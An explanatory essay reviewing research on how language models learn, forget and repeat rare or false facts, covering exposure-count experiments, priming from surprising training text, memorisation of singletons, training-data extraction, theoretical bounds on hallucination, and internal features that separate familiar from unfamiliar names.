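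Document counts of this kind cannot show how many exposures a fact needs, because many of the counted documents don't state the fact. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) controlled the number of exposures directly. They wrote short biographies of 20,000 invented people, each with six facts such as a birth city and an employer, and mixed them into ordinary web text. Some people's biographies appeared once, others 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 256 times, with varied wording and sentence order. The model had 42.5 million weights and trained on 1 billion tokens, of which the biographies made up 7.2 percent.

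The model rarely learned facts it had seen eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20 to 80 percent as exposures increased from roughly 10 to 100. The test was lenient because each prompt repeated a sentence template from training and only the first token of the answer had to be right. A model that fails this test would presumably also fail on a newly worded question.

But the number of exposures needed to learn a fact varies, even for the same architecture. When Lu and Zhang trained the same architecture on biographies alone, it recalled about half of the facts with one to eight exposures. That run was much shorter, at about 65 million tokens, so a fact with eight exposures recurred every 8 million tokens on average. In the web mixture, the average gap was 125 million tokens. Forgetting between exposures could explain the difference, though the two runs also differ in how much else the model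 had to learn. A page in a small fine-tuning set is closer to the biography run than to the web mixture.

Even the longer of these gaps is much shorter than every threshold that Chang and colleagues estimated. So a fact can recur often enough, by those estimates, for its gains to add up, and the model can still fail to give the right answer. The comparison is rough because their smallest model was more than 20 times larger than this one.

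Lu and Zhang mainly studied the effect of training with 4-bit arithmetic, which uses fewer computing resources but is less precise. In the web mixture, the less precise model needed 1.52 times as many exposures to reach the same recall, while its loss on ordinary text was only about 2 percent worse. A developer who watches the overall loss could easily miss a change in how well a model retains rare facts or rare falsehoods.

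The link between frequency and learning is less consistent in real text. The Wikipedia model that Gottesman and colleagues tested during training learned some very rare facts (8 percent) and forgot some very common ones (5.2 percent). These figures are summed over intervals of 20,000 steps, with each fact's frequency counted within a single interval. Frequency alone does not easily explain them. The model also learned the most facts in the last interval, when the learning rate was lowest.

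These results are weaker evidence against forgetting than they seem. A fact in the rarest group appeared in 1 to 10 passages in one interval of about 650 million tokens, and it may have appeared in others earlier. The researchers also counted a fact as learned if the model answered a single question about it correctly, and some questions, such as those about a person's religion, have few plausible answers. Still, the study does not support a strict minimum number of passages below which a model learns nothing.

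### What model size changes

The case is weaker for larger models. In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, the model with 7 billion weights gained more from each exposure than the one with 1 billion, and its estimated threshold was about four times longer at comparable stages. More pretraining did not increase the gain per exposure; longer training helps mainly by supplying more exposures.

The benefit of model size is less certain for the rarest facts. Gottesman and colleagues found that going from 170 million to one billion weights improved accuracy on facts whose subject and object appeared together in at least 100 passages, but did little for the others. Kandpal and colleagues found steady but slow gains on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. They extrapolated from 2022 models to estimate that a model would need around a quadrillion weights to answer such questions well,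 more than 5,000 times as many as the largest model they tested. Better data or training methods could have changed the trend since then. However, a 2026 Google survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, reports that failures on infrequent knowledge have persisted while average performance improved.

The figure of eight exposures therefore applies to a model with about 40 million weights. A much larger model probably needs fewer, whether the claim is true or false. None of these experiments establishes how many the largest current models need.

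### When the training data contradicts itself

Besides forgetting, the argument depends on true statements outnumbering false ones, as they do for the capital of France. The outcome is less obvious when the numbers are equal.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small transformers from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data, every wrong solution contained a random error. In another, all problems of the same type followed one consistent false rule. He then measured how much probability the model gave to the correct solution, as a share of the total for that solution and every wrong one that his error generator could have produced:

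share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …)

A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50 percent. With random errors, the model with 86 million weights scored 59.0 percent on the first set of problems and 59.4 percent on the second, a real but modest advantage for the correct solutions. Smaller models showed no advantage on the first set, partly because they assigned some probability to solutions that never occurred in the data. On the second set, models with 12 million or more weights showed the advantage.

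With the consistent false rule, true solutions had no advantage at any size. Scores ranged from 43.5 to 48.8 percent, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50 to the false solutions being slightly shorter, since shorter strings get more probability. Training did not remove a false answer that was as common as the true one and followed a pattern.

In an earlier version of the paper, he drew much stronger conclusions from a different measure, which compares the correct solution with one wrong solution at a time. He withdrew that evidence because the comparison automatically favours the correct solution. Suppose a model gives a 50 percent probability to the correct answer and spreads the other 50 percent evenly over ten possible errors. The model is as likely to be wrong as right, yet the correct answer wins every comparison by 50 percent to 5.

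Krestnikov's own data showed how large the distortion was. When he replaced one false rule with two and assigned them to problems at random, the correct solution's success rate in paired comparisons rose from 47 to 79 percent, but its share of the total probability barely changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 percent. He had taken the rise as a sign that models favour the truth because a single correct rule describes the data more compactly than a mixture of false ones. In a second experiment, he made one false rule progressively longer to describe. The correct solution's share rose from 55.6 to 71.8 percent against the one wrong answer in the data, but fell slightly against all possible wrong answers. He now treats compression as a motivation for the work rather than something he has measured.

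Splitting the errors does help someone asking a question, though. Under greedy decoding, a correct answer with 50 percent of the probability beats ten errors with 5 percent each. When Krestnikov had the largest of these models write out solutions with greedy decoding, it solved 52.8 percent of the problems after training with random errors and 35.5 percent after training with the consistent rule. The correct answer can remain the most likely one even when scattered errors outnumber it. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct one kept 36.1 percent of the probability, compared with the 20 percent that its frequency would predict.

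A consistent error does not have this disadvantage. When 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, the model favoured the false solution in 72 percent of paired comparisons, and at 80 percent it did so in 90 percent. The objection to paired comparisons doesn't apply here, because each problem has only one false solution. Fifty websites that retell the same story about Moss are closer to this case than to that of random errors.

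Larger models did not filter more. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, Krestnikov found that the correct answer's share was 54.5 to 56.8 percent with random errors and about 50 percent with the consistent rule, although these runs used a different architecture and new test problems. He cannot explain one exception, a consistent rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution. With that rule, the correct answer's share was 55.6 percent in the model with 86 million weights.

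Mathematics is also a limited guide to most other facts, because a model that has learned the method can predict a correct solution from the problem but not a random error. The name Airey, by contrast, doesn't follow from anything about the Skerrin lighthouse and is as arbitrary as Moss. Krestnikov also trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of them altered by a consistent substitution that turned every "France" into "Japan", and the true versions again had no advantage. He could not measure the effect of random substitutions in the same way, because there were too many possible false versions to add up.

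For arbitrary facts, the safest assumption is that a model that retains all the competing statements gives each answer roughly as often as it appeared in training. The model would then almost never repeat a lone claim that Lyon is the capital of France, but it would answer Moss about a quarter of the time if it had seen Moss once and Airey three times. All of this applies to statements that a model has learned well. Krestnikov's models processed each solution many times, since they trained on about 41 million characters drawn from only 10,000 short solutions.

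### A false page that nothing contradicts

The argument that correct statements will outweigh a false one fails when an obscure fact appears only once in the training data. Suppose the only page that names the keeper of the Skerrin lighthouse in 1902 had said Rudd by mistake instead of Pell. The training data would contain no correct statement to outweigh the error, so only forgetting could keep the model from repeating it.

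For a single false statement to have no lasting effect, the model would also have to forget it almost completely. When a model knows nothing about the keeper, it spreads its probability over many surnames. If 200 surnames each had a probability of 0.5 percent, a remaining gain of 0.1 in log probability would raise Rudd to 0.55 percent and make it the most likely name, so greedy decoding would produce it. In practice, some surnames are much more common than others, and later training shifts the probabilities of all of them, so a gain that small would often not change the answer. But changing a guess takes a much smaller gain than overturning a well-established answer, and models may forget some texts, particularly surprising ones, more slowly than the average passage.

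Lu and Zhang tested whether a small model could recall facts that appeared once in web text, and it hardly ever could. The closest equivalent for a larger model comes from Chang and colleagues, who added forty passages once each. They recorded probabilities but did not ask the model any questions.

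## The view that a single surprising statement can spread to other answers

Training on a false page can affect a model's answers about other subjects, because it changes weights that many facts share. The argument from forgetting is only about answers on the page's own subject. Researchers at Google DeepMind have measured the spread to other subjects, which they call priming. The term comes from psychology, where it means that exposure to one event can influence a person's response to a later, related one.

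### The vermilion experiment

For *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), Sun, Aksitov and colleagues built a set of 1,320 short texts called Outlandish, most of them written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each text contains one of 12 keywords, normally at the end: three colours (mauve, vermilion, purple), three places (Guatemala, Tajikistan, Canada), three jobs (nutritionist, electrician, teacher) and three foods (ramen, haggis, spaghetti). Every keyword has 110 texts, ten in each of 11 categories. The categories range from plain true facts, through boring and rambling stories and fantasies, to fantasies with their words in random order. Only one category contains encyclopedia-style articles that state falsehoods as fact, so the experiment tests surprising text more than false text.

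The researchers ran a separate experiment for each Outlandish text, on models from the PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama families. They inserted the text while the model was training on either Wikipedia or Alpaca, a fine-tuning set of instructions and answers. The text replaced one of the eight examples in each minibatch, for 20 consecutive minibatches with Alpaca or 40 with Wikipedia. The researchers then gave the model prompts that were unrelated to the text but on the same theme as its keyword.

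One text describes hurricanes as popular gathering places and ends by associating joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model also gave vermilion as the colour of sand, human skin and polluted water. Its answer for polluted water was "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". In some cases vermilion replaced an answer the model had previously given with high confidence, such as grey for sand.

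Sun and colleagues measured the effect with two ratios:

priming score = average over test prompts of [P after (keyword | test prompt) / P before (keyword | test prompt)]

memorisation score = P after (keyword | original text) / P before (keyword | original text)

P before and P after are the probabilities the model assigns to the keyword before and after training on the text. The priming score uses prompts that have no logical connection to the text, such as "The color of the sand typically is", while the memorisation score uses the words that precede the keyword in the text.

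The researchers could predict priming from the probability that the model assigned to the keyword at its place in the text before training. Of the eight measurements they took, which included the text's length, its readability and the model's overall loss on it, this probability correlated best with later priming. Texts whose keyword had a probability below about one in a thousand caused priming, while those above that threshold caused very little. The same relationship appeared in all three model families, in two sizes of PaLM-2, and in both kinds of training.

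This threshold does not separate false statements from true ones. A model that knows nothing about the Skerrin lighthouse would give a very low probability both to Pell, the name of its keeper in 1902, and to the wrong name, Rudd. If the result extends to surnames, which the researchers did not test, either name could then appear in answers about the keepers of other lighthouses.

Priming was much weaker, though still present, when the theme of the prompt differed from that of the keyword, for example when the prompt was about countries and the keyword was a colour. The relationship between surprise and priming was also much weaker when the researchers placed the text in the prompt instead of training on it. Priming scores for 100 statements from CounterFact, a collection of short false facts with a subject, a relation and an object, covered a narrower range than those for the Outlandish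 texts. Results from fantastical stories may therefore be a poor guide to how a simple false fact affects other answers.

### What a high priming score means

Because the score is a ratio, a large value does not necessarily mean that users will see the word. In an invented example, training raises the probability of "vermilion" from 0.00001 to 0.001 on each of four test prompts, so the priming score is 100. But a model sampling at temperature 1 would still choose the word only once in a thousand answers, and greedy decoding would almost certainly never choose it.

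The same score can also result from a much more serious effect. If the probability only doubles on three of the prompts but rises from 0.001 to 0.394 on the fourth, the average is again 100, but the model now gives vermilion in about 39 percent of its answers to the fourth prompt. Interpreting the average therefore requires the individual probabilities.

The comparison between texts with the same keyword is sounder. All 110 vermilion texts share the same test prompts and the same starting model, so the probabilities in the denominators are identical. One text can score higher than another only if the model ends up giving vermilion a higher probability on at least some prompts. Dividing by small numbers therefore can't explain the correlation with surprise. Sun and colleagues also sampled ten tokens after each prompt and counted how often the keyword appeared, and the results agreed with the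 ratios.

### How far this is from one page in pretraining

In the main experiments, the model trained on the same text 20 or 40 times in a row, and the text made up an eighth of each minibatch. In pretraining, a 600-token page in a batch of 4 million tokens makes up about one part in 6,700, a share more than 800 times smaller, and it gets one update instead of 20. The researchers also tested the model right after the repeated training, so their scores measure the effect near its peak, not what remains after long training on other text.

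A second experiment spaced out the exposures by including the text in only one of every K minibatches, with K between 1 and 50. The relationship between surprise and priming persisted across that range. With K at 20, three presentations of the text, each among 160 examples, were enough to show it. This is close to fine-tuning a model for three epochs on 160 examples, one of which is surprising, so the effect is a realistic risk with small fine-tuning sets.

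The result is weaker evidence about pretraining. The three exposures were only 20 updates apart, so the model would have lost little of each gain before the next exposure, judging by the forgetting rates that Chang and colleagues measured. The effect found after three exposures was also a correlation, which can be clear even if most of the increases in probability are too small to change an answer.

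Sun and colleagues also trained a model on two Outlandish texts with different themes at once. Each text caused as much priming as it did when used alone. This suggests that several surprising texts can have separate effects, but they tested only pairs.

### Why surprise might cause priming

A natural explanation is that a model has to change more to learn a surprising word. Raising a keyword's probability from 0.1 to nearly 1 adds 2.3 to its log probability, while raising it from 0.00001 adds 11.5. The more surprising word keeps producing large updates for longer. Its first update is only slightly stronger, since the slope of the loss with respect to the word's score has a size of 0.99999, compared with 0.9 for the less surprising word.

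This explanation seems incomplete, because priming doesn't always rise along with memorisation. Sun and colleagues tracked both scores through the first five updates and found that they rose together in PaLM-2 but not in Llama or Gemma. The pattern also differed in FLAN, a fine-tuned version of PaLM-2 with the same architecture, so architecture alone can't account for the differences. The researchers say the mechanism is still unknown.

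Another possible explanation is interference between similar subjects. If the hidden state for "the colour of sand" resembles the one for "the colour of joy", an update that attaches vermilion to joy will also raise its probability for sand. This would explain why priming is stronger within a theme than across themes, but not why the effect begins at a probability of about one in a thousand. The study did not measure how similar the hidden states were.

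### Two ways to reduce priming

The first remedy, which Sun and colleagues call the stepping-stone method, is to rewrite the text. They took the four texts that caused the most priming for each keyword, 48 in all, and had Gemini add explanations and a closely related word before the keyword. One original text reports a claim that ripe bananas are vermilion. The rewritten version first describes the fruit as a bright red-orange, then gives vermilion as the more accurate name. The added description makes "vermilion" much more probable before the model is trained on the text.

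This also tested whether surprise causes priming. The researchers chose the most extreme texts, and extreme scores tend to be lower on a second measurement whatever the researchers do. But they also tried rewording the texts and adding the logical consequences of the claim, and both reduced priming less than stepping stones did. The extra reduction supports a causal role for surprise, although the rewritten texts also differ from the originals in other ways.

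The second remedy discards the largest weight changes, the reverse of the usual practice. Sun and colleagues tried it after finding that keeping only the largest 15 percent of changes preserved both memorisation and priming, while keeping only the next largest 15 percent reduced priming. After 20 updates, they returned the 8 percent of weights that had changed most to their earlier values and kept all the other changes. In PaLM-2 this cut priming by a median of 96 percent without making the model worse at predicting Wikipedia text. Undoing only the largest 4 percent of changes had a mild effect.

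| Reduction in priming score | PaLM-2 | Gemma-2b | Llama-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping-stone rewriting | 75% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Undoing the largest 8% of weight changes | 96% | about 70% | about 50% |

Both methods left memorisation of the statement largely intact, which is what a developer would want when adding a true fact. If the fact is false, the model stops calling sand vermilion but can still complete the sentence about joy. Stepping-stone rewriting also requires someone to find the surprising words first, and in a pretraining set these would include an enormous number of correct rare names.

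### How long surprising statements last

An earlier study from the same group, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (Sun, Miller and colleagues, 2024), followed false statements through longer training. The researchers wrote five absurd claims, each two sentences long with four or five keywords. One was that mammals came from Uranus 79 million years ago, riding a space toilet. They reworded each claim 200 ways, so this experiment tests a false claim that appears in many documents. They also wrote a mundane version, which used the same keywords in sensible sentences, and a scrambled version with the words in random order.

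They inserted these texts while fine-tuning PaLM-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and checked whether its most likely token at each keyword's position was correct. After 200 presentations, the model still recalled the absurd claims 10,000 updates later. It forgot the mundane and scrambled versions much faster. The researchers report that facts that conflict with common knowledge last for tens of thousands of updates, and found similar persistence in models with between 128 million and 24 billion weights.

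The model forgot the keywords rapidly at first, but the forgetting then seemed to level off. After only ten presentations, the model still retained some of the keywords 10,000 updates later. Chang and colleagues estimated the longest gap between useful exposures by assuming that forgetting continues steadily until nothing is left, and this result is evidence against that assumption. In another run, one presentation every 1,200 updates was enough for perfect recall. The model's uncertainty about the keywords fell at each presentation, and much of each improvement lasted until the next.

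These results conflict less with the evidence for forgetting than they seem to, because "tens of thousands of steps" of this fine-tuning covers very little text by the standards of pretraining. Most of the experiments used minibatches of two examples, so 10,000 updates cover 20,000 examples. At an assumed 200 tokens each, that is 4 million tokens, the size of a single batch in the pretraining experiments of Chang and colleagues. The absurd text also made up half of any minibatch it appeared in. The number of tokens isn't all that matters, though, since each update changes the weights however small the batch is.

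The difference between absurd and mundane texts is harder to dismiss, since both went through the same training. It suggests that a model remembers a very surprising passage for longer than the average forgetting rate for plausible passages would predict. However, the result is based on five claims, all far stranger than an ordinary mistake. A page that credits Moss with the Skerrin lighthouse doesn't contradict anything most people know, so it is closer to the mundane texts in this respect.

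In these experiments, the falsehoods most likely to last were those that conflict with common knowledge, but ordinary pretraining data also contradicts those most often. If one pretraining page gave Lyon as the capital of France, the many pages that name Paris would counteract it. The fine-tuning data in this study presumably contained almost nothing to correct a claim about mammals from Uranus.

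The study also found priming. After training on the claim about mammals, the model used the number 79 for their running speed, the distance they travelled and their DNA content. The mundane and scrambled versions caused significantly less priming.

Sun and colleagues found a way to remove the false claims while fine-tuning continued. Every 500 updates, they kept only the largest 15 percent of the accumulated weight changes and undid the rest. Recall of the claims fell to near zero, and performance on the fine-tuning task was largely unaffected. The method worked whether the false text appeared once in 800 updates or about once in 30. The 2025 remedy does almost the opposite, undoing the largest changes and leaving memorisation intact. The remedies likely differ because the false text was rare in the 2024 experiment, so most of the large changes came from the fine-tuning task, whereas the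 surprising text was in every minibatch in the main 2025 experiments. Neither study tested this explanation.

### Why a good learner would memorise singletons

There is also a theoretical argument that models should retain things they have encountered only once. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, considers a program that learns to label examples, such as by naming the birds in photographs. The examples belong to many small groups, such as one species seen from an unusual angle, and the program has no advance information about how common each group is.

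Suppose the training data has n examples, and one group appears exactly once. If the group's true frequency is about 1/n, it will probably come up again, and remembering the label will help. If the group is far rarer, remembering the label is almost useless. A learner with one example can't tell these cases apart, so it has to memorise both to avoid missing the useful ones.

Feldman calculates what it costs not to do this. Each singleton that the learner fails to fit adds at least τ₁ to its expected error on new examples:

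τ₁ = E[α² (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is a group's frequency and E is the average over groups. The probability that a group appears exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the average frequency of groups that appear exactly once. One of Feldman's examples has 50,000 groups and 50,000 training examples, and the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. This makes τ₁ about 0.47/n. About 17 percent of the training examples are the only one from their group, so ignoring them all would add roughly 7 or 8 percentage points to the error rate.

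The argument applies to false labels too. A learner should memorise the label it has if it can't work out the right one from other examples and that label is more likely to be right than any alternative. A learner following this rule would accept Rudd as the lighthouse keeper if the only page on the subject named him. It would not need to memorise Moss, because three other pages name Airey. Feldman notes that memorising the error can do harm in such cases. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, likewise concludes that mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable from useful rare ones during training.

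Feldman's model describes the best possible learner on classification tasks, not a language model predicting text. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) is, by its own account, the first experimental test of the theory on language tasks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites both image and language studies as support for the theory, but says it is unclear how far the theoretical settings apply to more typical datasets. Even when memorising singletons would help a model, it may not be able to do so, as Allen-Zhu and Li's results with rarely repeated biographies show. The theory does show that a training method that gets better at retaining rare truths will also get better at retaining rare errors, unless it has some other source of information.

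### Passages that occur once in the training data

Some language models can reproduce text that appears in only one training document. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, selected 1,800 passages that looked memorised, and confirmed with the model's developers that more than 600 were word-for-word copies of training text. Some of these, including names, phone numbers and long random identifiers, each appeared in only one training document.

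However, a model can be exposed to a passage many times even if only one document contains it. GPT-2 trained for about 12 epochs, so it processed each document about 12 times. Carlini and colleagues also count the documents that contain a string rather than its occurrences, so a string repeated many times on one page still counts as one. Their result shows that a model can memorise a passage that appears in only one document, but not that it can do so after a single exposure.

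Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) provide more recent evidence in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*. They generated text with three open models and searched each model's full training data for matches. The models were Comma, which has 7 billion weights and was trained on openly licensed English text; DFM Decoder, which is Comma trained further, mainly on Danish; and the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3. The table gives the percentage of outputs containing a copied passage of at least 50 tokens whose first 50 tokens occur exactly once in the training data.

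| What the model received | Comma | DFM Decoder, Danish data | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 6.6 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| One common word | 3.6 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| An everyday sentence | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A sentence from a source similar to the training data | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 5.1 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

Ordinary sentences rarely led the models to copy text, which suggests that most users would seldom see copied passages. But these were base models, which have not been further trained as chat assistants, and Barmina and colleagues warn against applying the results to chat models without testing those models.

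According to the researchers, copies of a passage in Olmo 3's training data often sit in neighbouring documents that are nearly identical, so passages with a single copy are rare in every setting. When they counted passages with fewer than ten copies, rather than only one, the share of unprompted outputs rose from 0.4 to 30 percent. A web page that seems to be the only source of a claim may therefore have several near-copies that deduplication missed.

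The other two models may also have trained more than once on a statement that appears only once in their data. Comma trained on 2 trillion tokens from a collection of about 464 billion, or slightly more than four passes on average. DFM Decoder trained on about 20 billion tokens of Danish from a collection of 6.8 billion, or about three passes. None of these results shows what a model retains after one exposure.

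### Reciting a passage and asserting its claim

Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with fixed biographies showed that a model can recite a page without being able to use the page's claims in answers. It can recite the page by predicting each token from the exact words before it, but to answer a newly worded question about the Skerrin lighthouse, it has to connect the lighthouse with the designer's name.

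A recited passage may also include a warning that its claim is unreliable. The Outlandish text about vermilion bananas attributes the idea to a strange book full of nonsensical claims. A model that reproduces the whole text repeats this warning, but one that has learned only the link between bananas and vermilion may state as fact that bananas are vermilion.

The memorisation scores in the 2025 DeepMind study measure how well the model recites a single word, since it receives the original text up to the keyword. The priming scores measure whether that word appears in answers about other things. Neither score measures whether the model would answer a reworded question about joy with "vermilion". The search by Barmina and colleagues detects exact and nearly exact copies but not paraphrases, so if a model named Moss as the designer in its own words, the search would not trace the claim to the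 false page.

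## The view that most errors about rare facts are guesses

A model can learn from training that a question about who designed the Skerrin lighthouse calls for a surname without learning which one. It will then usually give a surname anyway, and almost any surname would be wrong. If most errors about rare facts arise this way, removing every false page from the training data would not prevent most of those errors.

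Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) state this argument mathematically in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They also asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion weights, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in the right season. A page with a false birthday could explain one of those dates, but probably not all three.

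### Why error-free data still produces errors

A model that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and neither does one that only recites documents from an error-free training set. But neither model is good at predicting new text, which is what pretraining rewards. Kalai and colleagues therefore examine models that do predict text well.

They compare generating true statements with the task of classifying statements as valid or not. In their test, half of the statements are true ones, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier. If there are |E| plausible false statements, it accepts a statement when it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. With |V| as the number of valid statements, they prove that

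error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it accepts and the share of real text those statements make up.

The proof follows from the two ways a classifier can fail. Suppose it accepts a tenth of the false statements. Each of those has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than a tenth of what the model generates. Suppose instead that it rejects true statements that make up a tenth of real text. Rejected statements must then make up about a tenth of a well-calibrated model's output. True ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of the output, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of that tenth is false. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements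 each make up half of the classification test.

Pretraining keeps δ small. If a model gave too much total probability to the statements it accepts, scaling those probabilities down would reduce its loss, so training tends to correct the excess. Kalai and colleagues point to GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so if the date is missing from the training data, no classifier can tell the true statement from the false ones. The inequality then converts this classification error into a rate of false statements.

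### The singleton bound

Estimating that rate requires knowing how often questions will concern facts missing from the training data. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The probability that the next observation is something new is roughly the share of observations so far that are of things seen exactly once. Something seen only once could easily have been missed, so a large number of such things suggests that the sample missed many others.

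In an invented example, a training set contains 1,000 statements of birthdays covering 300 people, of whom 200 appear once and 100 appear eight times each. The singleton rate is the share of statements about people who appear only once. Here it is 200/1,000, or 20 percent, although those people make up two-thirds of the 300. If questions about birthdays come in the same proportions as the statements, about one in five will concern a person who is not in the training set at all. The model can only guess at these, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. This is how Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20 percent of birthday facts wrong.

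This argument concerns errors about people who never appear in the training data, and it uses singletons only to help count those errors. A learner that remembered every singleton perfectly would still make them. Real models make more errors, because they must also guess at facts that they encountered in training but did not retain.

The full result contains corrections that the 20 percent example leaves out. With sr for the singleton rate, N for the number of training examples and |E| now for the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99 percent:

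error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The table applies it to birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20 percent and perfect calibration.

| Training examples | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | none |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% |

The round figure of 20 percent is therefore a good approximation only for very large sets of facts. For the 1,000 statements in the example, the theorem guarantees nothing, although Turing's estimate still suggests the rate would be near 20 percent.

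The theorem also assumes that every question has one correct answer, that all the candidates are equally likely, and that the answer to one question gives no clue to another. Birthdays come close to meeting these assumptions, but lighthouse designers don't, because an engineer who built one lighthouse on a coast is more likely than one who hasn't worked there to have built the next. A model that has learned such patterns can guess better than the bound allows. For a true-or-false question, which has only one wrong answer, the correction 2/|E| equals 2, so the bound is useless (Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions). The questions must also follow the same proportions as the training text. Users who ask mostly about obscure people will get more wrong answers than the singleton rate suggests.

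Finally, the theorem assumes error-free training data. It is therefore strong evidence that models can give false answers without training on false documents, but it can't show what share of real errors such documents cause. Kalai and colleagues list false training text as a separate source of errors and expect it to raise the error rate, but they don't analyse it formally.

A rough calculation shows when guesses would be the larger source of errors. Suppose a model is asked 1,000 birthday questions, 200 of them about people absent from its training data, and gets 199 of those 200 wrong. If it recalls an answer to each of the other 800, and 1 percent of those answers come from false pages, that adds 8 errors. Guesses then outnumber learned falsehoods by about 25 to 1. The two sources would produce equal numbers of errors only if about a quarter of the recalled answers were false. That share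 seems far too high for most kinds of facts, though it could be realistic for a subject that attracts hoaxes.

### Abstaining and the scoring of tests

The bound covers only base models and does not make false answers inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it is very badly calibrated as a predictor of text, as their inequality requires. Training after pretraining can move a language model toward this behavior by teaching it to decline questions.

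Kalai and colleagues say chat models still guess because of the tests that developers use to compare them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give it partial credit.

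They propose stating a confidence level t in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. Naming one surname out of 200 equally likely ones gains 0.005 points on average under ordinary scoring and loses about 8.95 points under this rule.

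The arithmetic is indisputable, but the claim that scoring makes hallucination persist rests on reasoning about incentives. Researchers could test it directly by training otherwise identical models towards benchmarks with different scoring rules and comparing how often the models guess.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

A model can decline the right questions only if it has some internal signal that distinguishes what it has learned from what it hasn't. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such signals in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that represent a hidden state as a few active features from a very large set.

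The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. Then they compared how often each feature was active at the last token of known and unknown names. Some features were active almost only for one group, and the best of them separated the groups for all four kinds of names. The top feature for unknown names was active for "Michael Joordan" and for a nonexistent Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

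To check whether these features affect answers, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the hidden states of the chat version of the 2-billion-weight model while it answered 100 questions about unknown names. With the unknown-name feature added, the model declined almost every question. When they changed the weights so that no layer could add that feature to the hidden state, it declined far fewer than normal. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one case it led the model to make up facts about a fictional player whom it declined to discuss without the feature.

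The researchers found these features in the base model, before any training to decline questions. Pretraining had evidently produced a signal for unfamiliar names, and fine-tuning later connected it to refusals. The signal also affects recall, since adding the unknown-name feature reduced upper-layer heads' attention to the name during the extraction step.

Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in an article on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered pickleball when they had it continue a plain sentence about the sport played by Michael Batkin, an unknown name, but in the chat format it replied that it could not find a record of him. In that format, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. For Michael Jordan, features for known names suppress that group, and the model answers basketball.

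The researchers confirmed this by intervening on the features. When they activated the known-name features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing the "known answer" features for Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport. But activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so Lindsey and colleagues believe they have found only part of the mechanism. Ferrando and colleagues also made large changes, around twice the size of the hidden state.

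Both sets of features respond mainly to how familiar a name is, not to whether the model has learned a particular fact about it. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper he did not write. The known-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. For a less well-known researcher, it declined without any intervention. The same problem could occur with the Skerrin lighthouse if thousands of pages mention it but only three name its designer. The familiar name would switch off the refusal, and the model would have to guess.

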